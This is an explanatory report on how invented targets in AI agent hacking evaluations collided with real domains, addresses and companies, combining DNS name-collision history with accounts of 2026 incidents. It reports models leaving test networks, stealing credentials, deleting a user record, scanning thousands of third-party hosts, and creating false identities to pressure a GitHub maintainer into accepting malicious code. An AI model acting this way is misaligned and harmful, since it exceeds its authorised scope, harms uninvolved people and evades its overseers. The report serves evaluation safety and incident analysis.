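# Keeping fictional targets in AI agent evaluations from resolving to real domains, addresses and organisations

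## How can a made-up test target turn out to be someone's real system?

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through many steps towards a goal. AI developers and outside firms run these tests before a model is released, partly to find out whether it could help an attacker break into computer systems. Such a test needs something to attack, usually a fictional target, which is a company the evaluators invent, with a name, a website, servers and a customer database that don't exist outside the test. The evaluators intend the agent to find this target only inside the test network, the set of machines, name servers and routes they build for the agent.

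A name or address invented for a test can belong to a real person or organisation. If the test network can also reach the internet, the agent may attack that owner's systems, as happened in the evaluations that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes.

### What evaluators build

Many security tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which human security specialists also use for training. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on another machine, and the agent must break into that machine and retrieve it. In Anthropic's version, the model receives a fictional scenario and an objective, and can choose its own method. A simple task may need only one or two machines, while a cyber range is a larger simulated network with enough hosts, services and documents for an attack to run through several stages.

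*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that builds such environments for AI developers, describes a scenario that tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get data from a production database. The model has to survey the company's assets, find and use private keys, gather information about the surrounding systems, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The scenario therefore needs a company with hosts to survey and keys to find, and the hosts need names.

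Anthropic explains that ranges commonly include realistic details because the evaluator wants to measure what a model could do in real settings. But a realistic-looking target gives the model no clear sign that it has left the simulation. Most of Anthropic's own cyber evaluations run without an internet connection, which would prevent the model from reaching a real system. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic.

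### From a typed name to a packet

Suppose a scenario's database server is named db.example.com. Standards reserve example.com for examples, so no private party can register it, but an evaluator who wanted realism would probably have picked a name that sounds more like a company's. Before the agent can connect, its machine has to resolve the name. *Special-Use Domain Names Problem Statement* (Lemon, 2017) defines name resolution as translating a symbolic name into whatever it refers to, most typically one or more IP addresses.

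On the public internet, the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. It is a tree, and a domain name is a path through it, written with the top of the tree on the right. In db.example.com, com is the top-level domain (TLD), example.com is the domain that a holder would register under it, and db is a host in that domain. The root zone is above com, and the naming community sets its policies through ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) uses "global DNS" for the tree under this root and "private DNS" for names that use the same protocol but don't rely on this root, or that are otherwise not generally available on the internet. A test network normally runs a private DNS, but a name can be spelled the same way in both, so its spelling doesn't show which one the evaluator meant.

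The agent now runs a command that connects to db.example.com. A small program on its machine, the stub resolver, passes the query to a recursive resolver, a server that does the searching. Mockapetris (1987) notes in *Domain names*, the specification on which the DNS still rests, that the stub presumably gets the addresses of its servers from a configuration file. The choice of recursive resolver is the first point at which a public answer can replace the private one. If the file lists a public resolver, or if a browser sends its queries to one over an encrypted web connection, the lookup bypasses the evaluator's private records.

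If the query does reach the evaluator's resolver, the resolver first checks what Mockapetris calls local information, which is the answers in its cache plus any zones (sections of the tree) that a local name server holds. The evaluator puts the private answer here, say 192.0.2.25, which comes from a block of addresses set aside for documentation. If the local server holds the whole example.com zone, it answers a query for a host the evaluator forgot to enter, such as hr.example.com, with NXDOMAIN, an error that means "this name does not exist". If the evaluator has entered only a few individual names, the resolver finds nothing for the forgotten host and continues its search on outside servers.

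The search order matters too. CircleID's *Name Collisions Why Every Enterprise Should Care* (2013) considers a company that uses a private suffix after checking that it doesn't exist in the public DNS. As long as it doesn't, the company can search its own namespace or the public one first and get the same result. Once the suffix appears in the public DNS, the order can determine whether staff reach their own systems.

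When the resolver can't find an answer locally, it looks for the nearest name servers it has on record, first for db.example.com, then for example.com, then for com, then for the root. If it has none, it uses a configured list of servers. Hoffman and Fujiwara note that many DNS programs come with the addresses of the public root servers built in. A resolver with default settings and an open route to the internet will therefore search the public DNS, even if nobody chose that. An evaluator can also cause this by setting the resolver to forward unanswered queries to another server that searches the public DNS.

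This behaviour is deliberate. Mockapetris's list of priorities for resolver designers puts "Get back an answer if at all possible" second, after limiting runaway work. That priority makes sense for the internet, but a test network should fail closed, returning an error or a dead end for any lookup the evaluator has not expressly provided for.

The resolver starts at the root and works down by delegation. A delegation is an entry in a parent zone that assigns a domain to its operator's name servers, which makes the domain resolvable. The root servers return the name servers for com, those servers return the name servers for example.com, and those return an address, such as 203.0.113.80, or an error. The search ends early with an error if the top-level domain does not exist or nobody has registered the domain. A domain that returns an error today can therefore resolve to someone's address after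 it is registered.

Aliases are a less obvious route to a real system. A private DNS record may hold a second name instead of an address, and the resolver then looks up that name. If the evaluator's server has no record for it, the lookup can end in the public DNS even though the first answer was private.

Once the agent's machine has an address from the DNS, it puts that address on a packet, and each router along the way forwards the packet by the most specific matching route in its table. A packet whose address matches no other route takes the default route, which on most networks leads to the internet. A packet for 203.0.113.80 will leave that way, and so will a packet for the private server at 192.0.2.25 if the evaluator forgets to give the test network its own route to that address. No machine should answer at documentation addresses like these, but an address that the evaluator made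 up may well have an owner.

### Names, addresses and entities

Name collisions predate AI agents. The first documented definition of one appeared in a study that the consultancy Interisle delivered to ICANN in August 2013, when ICANN was about to add many new TLDs to the root. ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) reproduces the definition, which uses the term "semantic domain" for a setting in which a name has a particular meaning, such as one company's network or the global DNS. Two names collide when they are the same string but come from different semantic domains, and one appears in the other's domain, where a person or program mistakes it for a name that belongs there.

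Slides that preceded Interisle's 2013 study, *Name Collision in the DNS*, use a printer as an example. A computer reaches the printer by a local name that contains a dot, so it looks like a DNS name but does not exist in the public DNS. ICANN then delegates the last part of the name as a new top-level domain, and a Herr Drucker registers "printer" under it. A public DNS query for the name now returns a pointer to Herr Drucker, so mail, voice calls and web traffic may go to the wrong place.

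A fictional target fits this definition. The evaluator gives a string one meaning inside the test network, the public DNS gives it another, and the agent mistakes the public meaning for the private one. The definition does not require the private name to be old or to sit under a new TLD. Some later definitions are narrower. In an internet draft, Matthew Thomas counts a collision only when a query for a private name reaches the public DNS and the response indicates that the name exists there. He adds that many installed systems depend, explicitly or implicitly, on the public DNS continuing to report that a suffix does not exist. An evaluator who looks up an invented name, gets an error and builds a scenario on it also depends on the public DNS continuing to return that error.

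The two cases differ in the history of the name and in who gets hurt. Herr Drucker's neighbour had used the printer's name for some time before the public version appeared, and private names like that can leave traces in the queries that reach public servers. A name that an evaluator makes up for one test has no such history for researchers to find, and its public owner may already have held it for years. The evaluator's name is also easy to change, because no office's computers depend on it.

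When a private name matches a public one, the harm usually falls on the user of the private name. ICANN's *NCAP Study 2* lists stolen credentials, leaked documents and injected code among the dangers once an outsider can answer private queries. In an evaluation, the owner of the public name is also at risk, because the agent has instructions to break in.

If an evaluator registers a domain for a test and later lets it lapse, the next holder will receive whatever old copies of the test still send there. CircleID's *The Real Uneven Playing Field of Name Collisions* (2014) doesn't count a change of registrant, where a domain that already exists in the public DNS passes to a new holder, as a name collision, but the effect on the new holder is the same.

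An invented IP address can belong to a real system, and an agent can connect to it directly, without a domain lookup. Scenarios contain many IP addresses, in configuration files, logs and network diagrams. IPv4, the older address format, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and most are already assigned, so an evaluator who types one at random will probably pick one that belongs to someone. Addresses from the private ranges, which every organisation may reuse on its own network, avoid that problem but create a smaller one, because the same address may refer to one machine in the test and another in the evaluator's office.

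The third kind of collision involves entities, meaning companies, software packages, people and accounts. Here every technical step can work correctly while the agent mistakes a real entity for the fictional target. An agent that knows only the name of its target company searches for it, finds a real business with that name, and resolves the business's real domain to its real address. The names don't have to match exactly. In one of Irregular's runs, a model strayed to a site whose name was only similar. With packages, the agent can also create the real counterpart itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a document in the scenario mentioned a package that did not exist, and the model published one under that name in the real public registry.

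### Four conditions for harm

A collision alone hurts nobody. For a fictional target to lead to real damage, four things have to be true during the same run:

1. The identifier, whether a name, an address or an account, belongs to someone real, or the agent can claim it in a real registry.
2. The test network returns the public answer or permits the agent to get it elsewhere.
3. A route leads from the agent's machine to the real system.
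4. The agent acts on what it reaches.

Reserved domain names and documentation addresses remove the first condition, because no private party can hold them. No standard reserves company or package names, so evaluators have to check whether those names already have owners, and the results go out of date. Irregular usually runs such a check but still missed a little-known domain. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people constantly register new domains. ICANN's report similarly describes any analysis of name collisions as "point-in-time", though its own assessments were much larger.

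A resolver that fails closed handles the second condition for lookups. It does not stop an agent that already has a public address from a document, which is why the third condition matters so much. Blocking egress, meaning traffic that leaves the test network, works against all three kinds of collision. It also stops an agent that gives up on its assigned target and scans the internet for another, which a safe name would not prevent. Tests that need live internet access have to limit the permitted destinations instead.

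The fourth condition depends on the agent. Evaluators can tell it which systems and actions are permitted, and they can watch a run and halt it. Instructions help, but less reliably than having no network route to the real system. Irregular's prompt gave both the target's name and its internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

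Removing any one of the four conditions would in principle prevent this, but they tend to occur together because a single mistake, leaving internet access on, can supply both the public answer and the route. The same mistake can also affect the agent's conduct. In all four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A model that accepts such a prompt has a reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise.

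## What happened when agents under test attacked real organisations in 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No name collision was involved, but the news led Anthropic to search its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic found that agents had attacked a real company because a fictional one in the test had the same name. Irregular had built that test, and within a week OpenAI and Meta also disclosed attacks during Irregular's tests of their models.

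### A fictional company with a real domain

The fictional company was the target in the malicious-employee scenario, and Irregular's background check had missed a real company with the same name. The prompt also gave the simulated company's internal addresses, so an agent could start work without looking up the name.

Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew until late July that the internet connection was open. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude models ruled out internet access but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company.

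Anthropic has given two accounts of how those runs left the simulation. In July, it wrote that the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target and then discovered the real company online. In September, after a closer look at one of the four runs, it reported that the model had spent most of the session attacking the simulated target. The model's task was to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. It looked for anything else that belonged to the company only after about 1,800 actions (commands or other tool uses) had failed to find the name. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application was open to the internet.

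The attack on the real company took about 150 actions. The model downloaded all the users' email addresses, counted 433, and noted in its reasoning that they were real people, but it took the site to be part of the exercise. It read user data and found secrets stored in the system. It then called an account-deletion function, which probably removed a real user's record, and downloaded chat histories. It stopped when the application's backend no longer responded. Anthropic describes this as the most aggressive of the four runs, which were otherwise largely similar.

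Across all four runs, the model took credentials for the application and its infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of live production data. It needed only basic techniques. According to Irregular, the real domain lacked several common protections, and most frontier models could easily exploit it. Other agents had probably broken in already. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model found accounts with addresses such as ctf@example.com, which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

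The model that ended up on a site whose name was only similar to its target's obtained credentials that someone had posted there publicly. Irregular doesn't say whose model it was. A check for exact name matches would not have flagged that site. It might not have flagged the main victim either. Anthropic said in July that the fictional target and the victim shared a name, but in September it described their names as nearly identical, and nobody has published them.

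### How rare the attacks were

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In four of the six, Claude attacked the company with the shared name. In another, it published a malicious software package in a public registry, and in the last it broke into a company that it found by scanning the internet. Irregular separately reports that such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

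Neither figure measures how dangerous a shared name is, because neither company says how many times the shared-name scenario ran with internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs presumably include many tests in which the name never appeared. If the scenario made up only a small part of the total, its rate of attacks was much higher than one in 23,500.

The July count was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set of runs that its earlier search had missed, which included a fourth incident, dating from January. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including model training and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts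 to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Even a very low rate of attacks on real systems produces some when evaluators run enough tests. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the upper limit of Irregular's figure, ten rounds of 5,000 simulations each would produce about five attacks.

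Such attacks are also hard to notice. Agents are supposed to hack during these tests, so ordinary monitoring tools flag much of their expected activity. Irregular compares spotting a real attack in the logs to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack". By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity, although the earliest incident dated from April. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that their tests have stayed inside the test network.

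### Which disclosures concern the same scenario

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported a case that matches Anthropic's. In one of Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional target coincided with a real domain. The prompt given to OpenAI's models also ruled out internet access, although the connection was open. One of the models exploited a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI doesn't name the model. At the time of the report, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on.

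Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited sources who said it had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and other outlets after the report. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed the model's internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular and compared the attack with the earlier ones. The spokesperson doesn't mention a shared name in the quoted statement.

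The evidence for a shared name comes from Irregular. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). That could refer to the open connection alone. But Irregular later wrote that the shared-name incident itself involved "a few of our customers", who had disclosed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are the three customers known to have made such disclosures, so Meta's model probably ran the same scenario. Irregular also wrote that different models targeted a single real domain. If that covers all three customers, models from three developers attacked the same organisation.

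In a separate case reported that August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached the code-sharing site GitHub during a test by the US firm Frontier Security. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* reports the firm's view that the model bypassed its sandbox, and adds that Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over whether the test's configuration was at fault. Neither report connects the case to Irregular's scenario.

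Irregular and Anthropic differ on how many scenarios had the problem. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that every disclosure after July 30 concerns the same underlying issue. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it places the fourth incident in another challenge within the same environment. Both can be right if Irregular means only the name collision, the incident its post mainly discusses. But the open internet connection affected at least four scenarios. Renaming the fictional company would have fixed one of them and left the others connected.

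### Attacks that needed no shared name

Two of Anthropic's other incidents began when an agent lost its target. In one, an unreleased research model was attacking machines it could reach through a gateway. The evaluation environment was set to run the target machine for only 24 hours and shut it down while the model was still working. The model searched for the missing target and got onto the internet through the target machines, which had their own live connection.

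The model then scanned the network addresses around its target's address. Anthropic says it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. The model assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets, but they belonged to unrelated third parties. It read credentials from an exposed debug page and used SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web application's input. It tried several systems and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

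In this incident, the model chose its victim by network address, and Anthropic reports no name collision. A target hosted on a machine rented from a cloud provider often has an address next to those of other customers' machines, however carefully the evaluator names it.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost access to its own target after assigning it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, which failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation software. It tried to end the task seven more times. Eventually it found the same route to the internet that the research model later used. It entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file and gained administrator access. It also read one person's private information and changed settings to make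 the machine easier to enter. The session ended when the model used up its text allowance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation, with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

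In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had exposed on GitHub. The model also opened public internet access to a name server that held attack code, although there is no evidence that any real resolver queried it.

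The agents AISI describes used GitHub and its users as a way into the simulated network. AISI reports no confusion between a fictional organisation and a real one, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it mistook that company for its target. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

About 8% of AISI's runs involved such actions, far above Irregular's rate. The two figures don't isolate the effect of internet access, because the tasks and the mix of models differed, and Irregular's total may include many runs without a connection. Like Anthropic's agents, many of AISI's were stuck. A mistake in some prompts led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI cautions that this can't be the full explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions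 they needed.

### The October attempts on Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events during a third-party alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The events involved a company called Trajectory Labs, PBC. The agents probed the site and impersonated staff but did not access private data.

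It is unclear from Epoch AI's summary whether the test scenario named the organisation. If it did, the evaluators had written a real party into the test and would have learned nothing new from a search for accidental matches. Otherwise, the agents found the site some other way, and the case is closer to the research model's scan. Either way, the agents could reach a live website, so a test of conduct can expose outsiders to attack even if it isn't meant to measure hacking ability.

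### Gaps in the published accounts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have not named the company whose domain matched, which protects it from further attacks. Irregular says the domain was little known, which may be accurate. But without the company's name, outsiders can't check whether an ordinary web search or domain register lookup would have found the match, so they can't judge how thorough Irregular's background check was.

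The accounts also leave out how the agents got from the name to the real company's address. An agent might have looked up the name through the test network's resolver, looked it up through a public resolver, or found the site through a web search. A test network resolver that fails closed would have stopped only the first of these. Anthropic reports that the model searched for other things belonging to the fictional company, but doesn't describe the search.

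No one has published the setting that left the internet open. Anthropic attributes the open access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. On August 7, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to describe the misconfiguration and provide a time-stamped timeline, the model's full instructions and complete transcripts. She also asked whether the task was solvable as designed, which would show whether Meta's model was stuck as well. Her letter describes the models as having succeeded in gaining unauthorised internet access, but the companies report that the connection was already open in Irregular's tests.

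Even the descriptions of the shared-name task differ slightly. Irregular describes an employee who extracts data from a production database, while Anthropic describes a search for one user's name in a chat application. Both could describe the same exercise, since the name might be in that database, or they could describe two versions of it. The transcripts would probably show which. Anthropic has released the transcript from the package incident but withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to the transcripts.

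The earliest accounts are provisional. Between July and September, Anthropic corrected its count of incidents and withdrew its confident statements about what the models had believed. OpenAI and Meta gave their accounts of Irregular's tests in the first week of August, while Irregular was still investigating.

### Which single change would have stopped each attack

The table applies the conditions for harm to each case. The last column lists changes to the task, the instructions or the supervision that might also have prevented the harm.

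| Case | A name nobody else owned | No route to the internet | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a shared name | Probably enough | Enough | A clear statement of scope |
| Target shut down after 24 hours | No help | Enough | A target that stayed up, or permission to stop |
| Target lost to an address conflict | No help | Enough | A working command to end the task |
| AISI's simulated networks | No help | Enough, but agents could not download tools | Limits on internet use, or live monitoring |
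| Epoch AI's website | Unknown | Enough | Unknown |

A different name would very likely have protected the company in Irregular's scenario, because the name made Claude Opus 4.7 treat that company as its target. It might not have protected others, since an agent that has run out of other options may accept a poor match. One model settled for a site with only a similar name, and the research model attacked its target's neighbours with no name to guide it.

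Blocking outbound traffic is the only change that would have stopped all of Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The block has to cover every machine in the test network, because the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. A firewall on the model's own machine would not have been enough.

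The evidence that stating the scope in the prompt would prevent such attacks is weaker. Anthropic thinks it likely that Claude would have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt did identify the networks that its agents could attack and listed several systems that they could not. Some agents still acted against outsiders. But AISI had not told them how they could use the internet, so its runs don't show how well a complete set of rules would have worked.

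Live monitoring might have shortened AISI's incident. Its security team contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but did not notice it until July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The team noticed only because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

AISI could also have limited internet access without removing it. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would not have been enough, because the agent submitted its malicious code there. The controls would also have had to stop agents from posting to GitHub while letting them download tools from it.

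## What do DNS name-collision studies show about private names meeting public ones?

ICANN says name collisions may date to the late 1980s, but most of the research began around 2012, when companies applied to create hundreds of new top-level domains. Private networks already used many of the proposed names, and ICANN had to work out what would happen when the public DNS began to answer queries that had always returned an error.

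### How private names reach public servers

A private name leaks when a device looks it up through a resolver that has no private record of it. If the name's TLD doesn't exist publicly, the search normally ends at a root server, which returns an NXDOMAIN error. This is usually harmless, and software that relies on the error tries its next option.

Search lists produce many of these queries. A search list is a set of domain suffixes that a computer adds to short names, so that people don't have to type the full ones. Suppose a company keeps its payroll database at db.payroll.example, a name that only the office resolver knows. The company's laptops have two suffixes in their search lists, berlin.payroll.example and payroll.example. An employee in the office types "db":

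1. The laptop adds the first suffix and asks for db.berlin.payroll.example. The office resolver has no such host and returns NXDOMAIN.
2. The laptop adds the second suffix and asks for db.payroll.example. The office resolver finds the private record and returns 192.0.2.25.

The employee then takes the laptop home and types "db" again. The search list hasn't changed, but the queries now go to the internet provider's resolver. That resolver queries a root server for "example", gets a response that no such TLD exists, and stops before looking up "payroll" or "db". Both lookups fail this way, and both may leave a record at the root.

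If the root zone delegated .example and someone had registered "payroll" under it, the laptop could connect to a stranger's machine at 203.0.113.80. That can't happen here because standards reserve .example, but companies had built their networks on unreserved endings such as .corp, .ads and .office.

Short names that contain a dot are riskier because systems can treat them as complete. An employee might type db.test and expect the laptop to expand it to db.test.example.com. Some systems look up the name as typed first and use the search list only if that fails. If .test became a public TLD (it can't, because it is also reserved), the first lookup could return a public answer, and the laptop would never try the private name. ICANN also found a report of a computer that dropped the last label of its suffix when a lookup failed. With the suffix test.example, such a computer would turn "db"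 into db.test.

Web Proxy Auto-Discovery (WPAD) makes the same behaviour more dangerous. Some organisations route staff web traffic through a proxy, a server that fetches pages for the user, and WPAD lets a browser find the proxy automatically. The browser puts "wpad" in front of the computer's suffix. With the suffix berlin.example.com, it looks up wpad.berlin.example.com and, if that fails, wpad.example.com. When a lookup succeeds, the browser downloads a script from that address and uses it to choose a proxy. Anyone who controls the answer to that lookup can read or alter the user's unencrypted web traffic, and can at least see which sites the user visits over encrypted connections.

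In 2016, Chen and colleagues at the registry operator Verisign and the University of Michigan studied how new TLDs might make this old attack easier. They estimated that up to 238,000 queries a day might leak from private networks in a form that attackers could exploit, though Verisign had seen no evidence that anyone was doing so (Murphy, 2016, *Verisign says new gTLDs put millions at risk*). In 2017 the group extended this work to other client software in *Client-side Name Collision Vulnerability in the New gTLD Era*. ICANN credits publications from this period with identifying exploitable query patterns, typically from protocols that let devices find services without manual setup. Such work shifted attention from how many queries leak to what each query is for, since a single leaked WPAD lookup can expose everything a person does on the web, while thousands of lookups for a misspelled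 name may expose nothing.

### A placeholder that someone registered

A WPAD collision harmed home users in 2017. ICANN received seven complaints about it and traced the cause in the first of two root-cause analyses. Some home routers, including versions of the D-Link DIR-615, gave every device on the network the suffix domain.name. The manufacturer had probably meant this as sample text for a settings field. But .name has been a public TLD since 2002, and devices behind these routers looked up wpad.domain.name, which anyone could register.

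Someone registered the name in 2012. Over the next four years, a database of DNS answers collected worldwide recorded an address for it only during the first ten days. The registration apparently lapsed in 2016. In September 2017 a new registrant pointed the name at working servers. Some browsers that requested proxy instructions then received a file that sent their traffic through a proxy chosen by the registrant. Users in Brazil, Italy and South Africa posted complaints online.

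In 2021, ICANN's researchers requested the file from 56 locations in 26 countries. Six received proxy instructions, and the other 50 received an empty file. The researchers also tested the proxy on 500 popular websites. It didn't interfere with encrypted connections, but when it couldn't reach a site over an unencrypted connection, it returned a page that led to advertisements. The chief executive of the company behind the registration told them the name belonged to a "public proxy project" and that the company had supplied the instructions in some countries by mistake. Verisign, which runs .name, removed the delegation in December 2021.

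### What the root-server counts measured

In 2013, Interisle carried out the first name-collision study that ICANN commissioned, looking for collisions before they happened. It searched two 48-hour samples of root-server queries, from 2012 and 2013, for the TLDs that companies had applied for. The samples came from the "Day in the Life of the Internet" exercises, in which root-server operators volunteer their traffic for research. Queries for .home and .corp far outnumbered those for the other proposed names.

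Interisle concluded that almost any new TLD would carry some risk, which came from the consequences of a collision rather than the collision itself. It warned that traffic could be misdirected and that browsers might expose cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in) to the wrong site. It was also concerned that a company with a certificate identifying it as the owner of an internal name could use it to impersonate whoever later owned that name publicly.

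Interisle's study covers the probability of collisions in much more depth than their severity. Strutt, in *Looking at corp.com as a proxy for .corp*, describes probability as Interisle's primary focus. Kurt Pritz, a former ICANN executive, pointed out on Domain Incite in 2013 that Interisle had listed possible harms without linking them to specific query types. He found nothing wrong with that, given the time available, but thought search lists were the key issue. About half a dozen companies, mostly applicants for new TLDs, bought servers to analyse the root captures themselves.

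ICANN initially used query counts to decide which TLDs were safe. According to a talk at APRICOT (2017), a network operators' conference, queries to two unused country TLDs, .bv and .sj, gave a fair indication of the background noise. Nobody had a valid operational reason to query either, so the traffic presumably came from errors and stray software. The speaker cautioned that query volume was only one measure of safety and might not be the most important.

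In October 2013, ICANN's Board deferred .home and .corp indefinitely. Most other new TLDs could go ahead if their operators blocked every second-level name that appeared in the captures, so that private users of those names would still get an error. This protected only names that had leaked during the captures. ICANN counts 370 TLDs that entered the root zone under this rule.

JAS Global Advisors, a consultancy that ICANN hired to design a longer-term policy, used the same captures in its 2014 report. Besides query volume, it examined how many networks the queries came from, which labels they contained, whether the labels were random, and how the traffic changed over time. JAS connected many .corp queries to Active Directory, the Microsoft software that companies use to manage accounts and computers. More than a decade earlier, Microsoft had used "corp" in a configuration example, and administrators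 had copied it. JAS recommended protecting .corp, .home and .mail in a similar way to private IP address ranges, and ICANN deferred .mail as well.

ICANN's *Case Study of Collision Strings* (2022) re-examined these three names using data from two of the 13 root-server identities. Six undelegated strings received more than 100 million queries a day: .corp, .home, .internal, .lan, .local and .mail. Traffic to .corp and .home had grown and came from more sources than before, partly because people had taken office devices home during the pandemic. Microsoft products accounted for most of the .corp queries, so a fix by Microsoft might remove many of them, but the researchers found no dominant source for .home.

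Query volume poorly predicted which strings ICANN would approve as TLDs. ICANN withheld .mail, but six strings with more queries in Interisle's data, including .network, .ads and .dev, became public TLDs. People later reported collisions under all six, with seven reports for .network. ICANN now advises against rejecting a TLD on volume alone. It also considers how diverse the queries are and calls for a qualitative review of each string.

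### Why root-server data undercount collisions

Root servers receive only the queries that resolvers can't answer themselves, and those queries contain the full name only if the resolver doesn't shorten it. Resolvers have become better at both answering and shortening queries. If 1,000 laptops use the same resolver and each looks up db.payroll.example, the resolver queries a root server once, caches the error and returns it to the other 999. With a newer technique, a cryptographically signed response can show that no TLDs exist in an alphabetical range, so the resolver can reject other names in that range without querying a root server.

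A resolver that uses query minimisation sends the root server only the last label of a name, such as "example" instead of the full name of the payroll database. Researchers then cannot tell whether the query concerned a database, a proxy or a typing error. In the 2021 capture, about 12% of the resolvers that researchers could classify at one root server did this. Some resolvers also keep their own copy of the root zone, so they never need to query a root server about a missing TLD.

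Large public resolvers make it harder to count who is affected, because one resolver can represent users on many networks. ICANN found that the most frequently queried nonexistent TLDs ranked differently at root servers and public resolvers. Data from any single root server is also incomplete, and one server received traffic from only about two-thirds of even those resolvers above a set query rate. The yearly captures last just two days, and some operators hide the addresses of the resolvers that sent the queries.

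A private name that stays on its own network doesn't appear in queries to the DNS root servers. Its users would still have a problem if the name leaked after someone registered it publicly. Interisle warned in 2013 that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and that even strings that looked low-risk might be in wide private use.

ICANN's researchers later disagreed about how far to take this principle. The first study in ICANN's Name Collision Analysis Project, from 2020, accepted it but argued that years without evidence of serious harm made such harm less likely. This is reasonable if victims would probably have noticed and reported the harm. But ICANN's website invited reports only from people suffering "demonstrably severe harm" until ICANN changed the reporting form, and users of the hijacked proxy name often didn't know what was wrong or whom to tell.

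Query counts can also be too high, because anyone who wants to obstruct a rival's application for a TLD can send fake queries for it. ICANN has no reliable way to tell these from real leaks.

### Breaking things on purpose

ICANN also needed a way to warn users of private names before strangers could register them. In *Controlled interruption as a means to prevent name collisions*, Schmidt (2014), JAS's chief executive, proposed making lookups of those names fail in a harmless but noticeable way. He drew on ICANN's policy for expired domains, which stop working for a while before anyone else can register them, so that an owner who forgot to renew will notice.

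Under controlled interruption, the servers of a new TLD answer every address query with 127.0.53.53. CircleID's *The Name Collision Conference* (2014) explains that every address beginning with 127 refers to the computer that uses it, so the traffic never leaves the machine. If .example were a new TLD, the employee at home would type "db", the laptop would try to connect to itself, and the application would fail. The repeated 53 hints at a DNS problem, since DNS servers listen on port 53. An administrator who searched the web for the address would find ICANN's explanation.

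ICANN has required controlled interruption for every new TLD since August 2014. Schmidt first suggested a period of 120 days, and JAS later recommended 90. ICANN's second root-cause analysis covered the first 100 days after delegation for the 885 TLDs added between August 2014 and June 2021. Because every query received an answer during controlled interruption, a database of successful lookups also recorded private names that had previously returned only errors.

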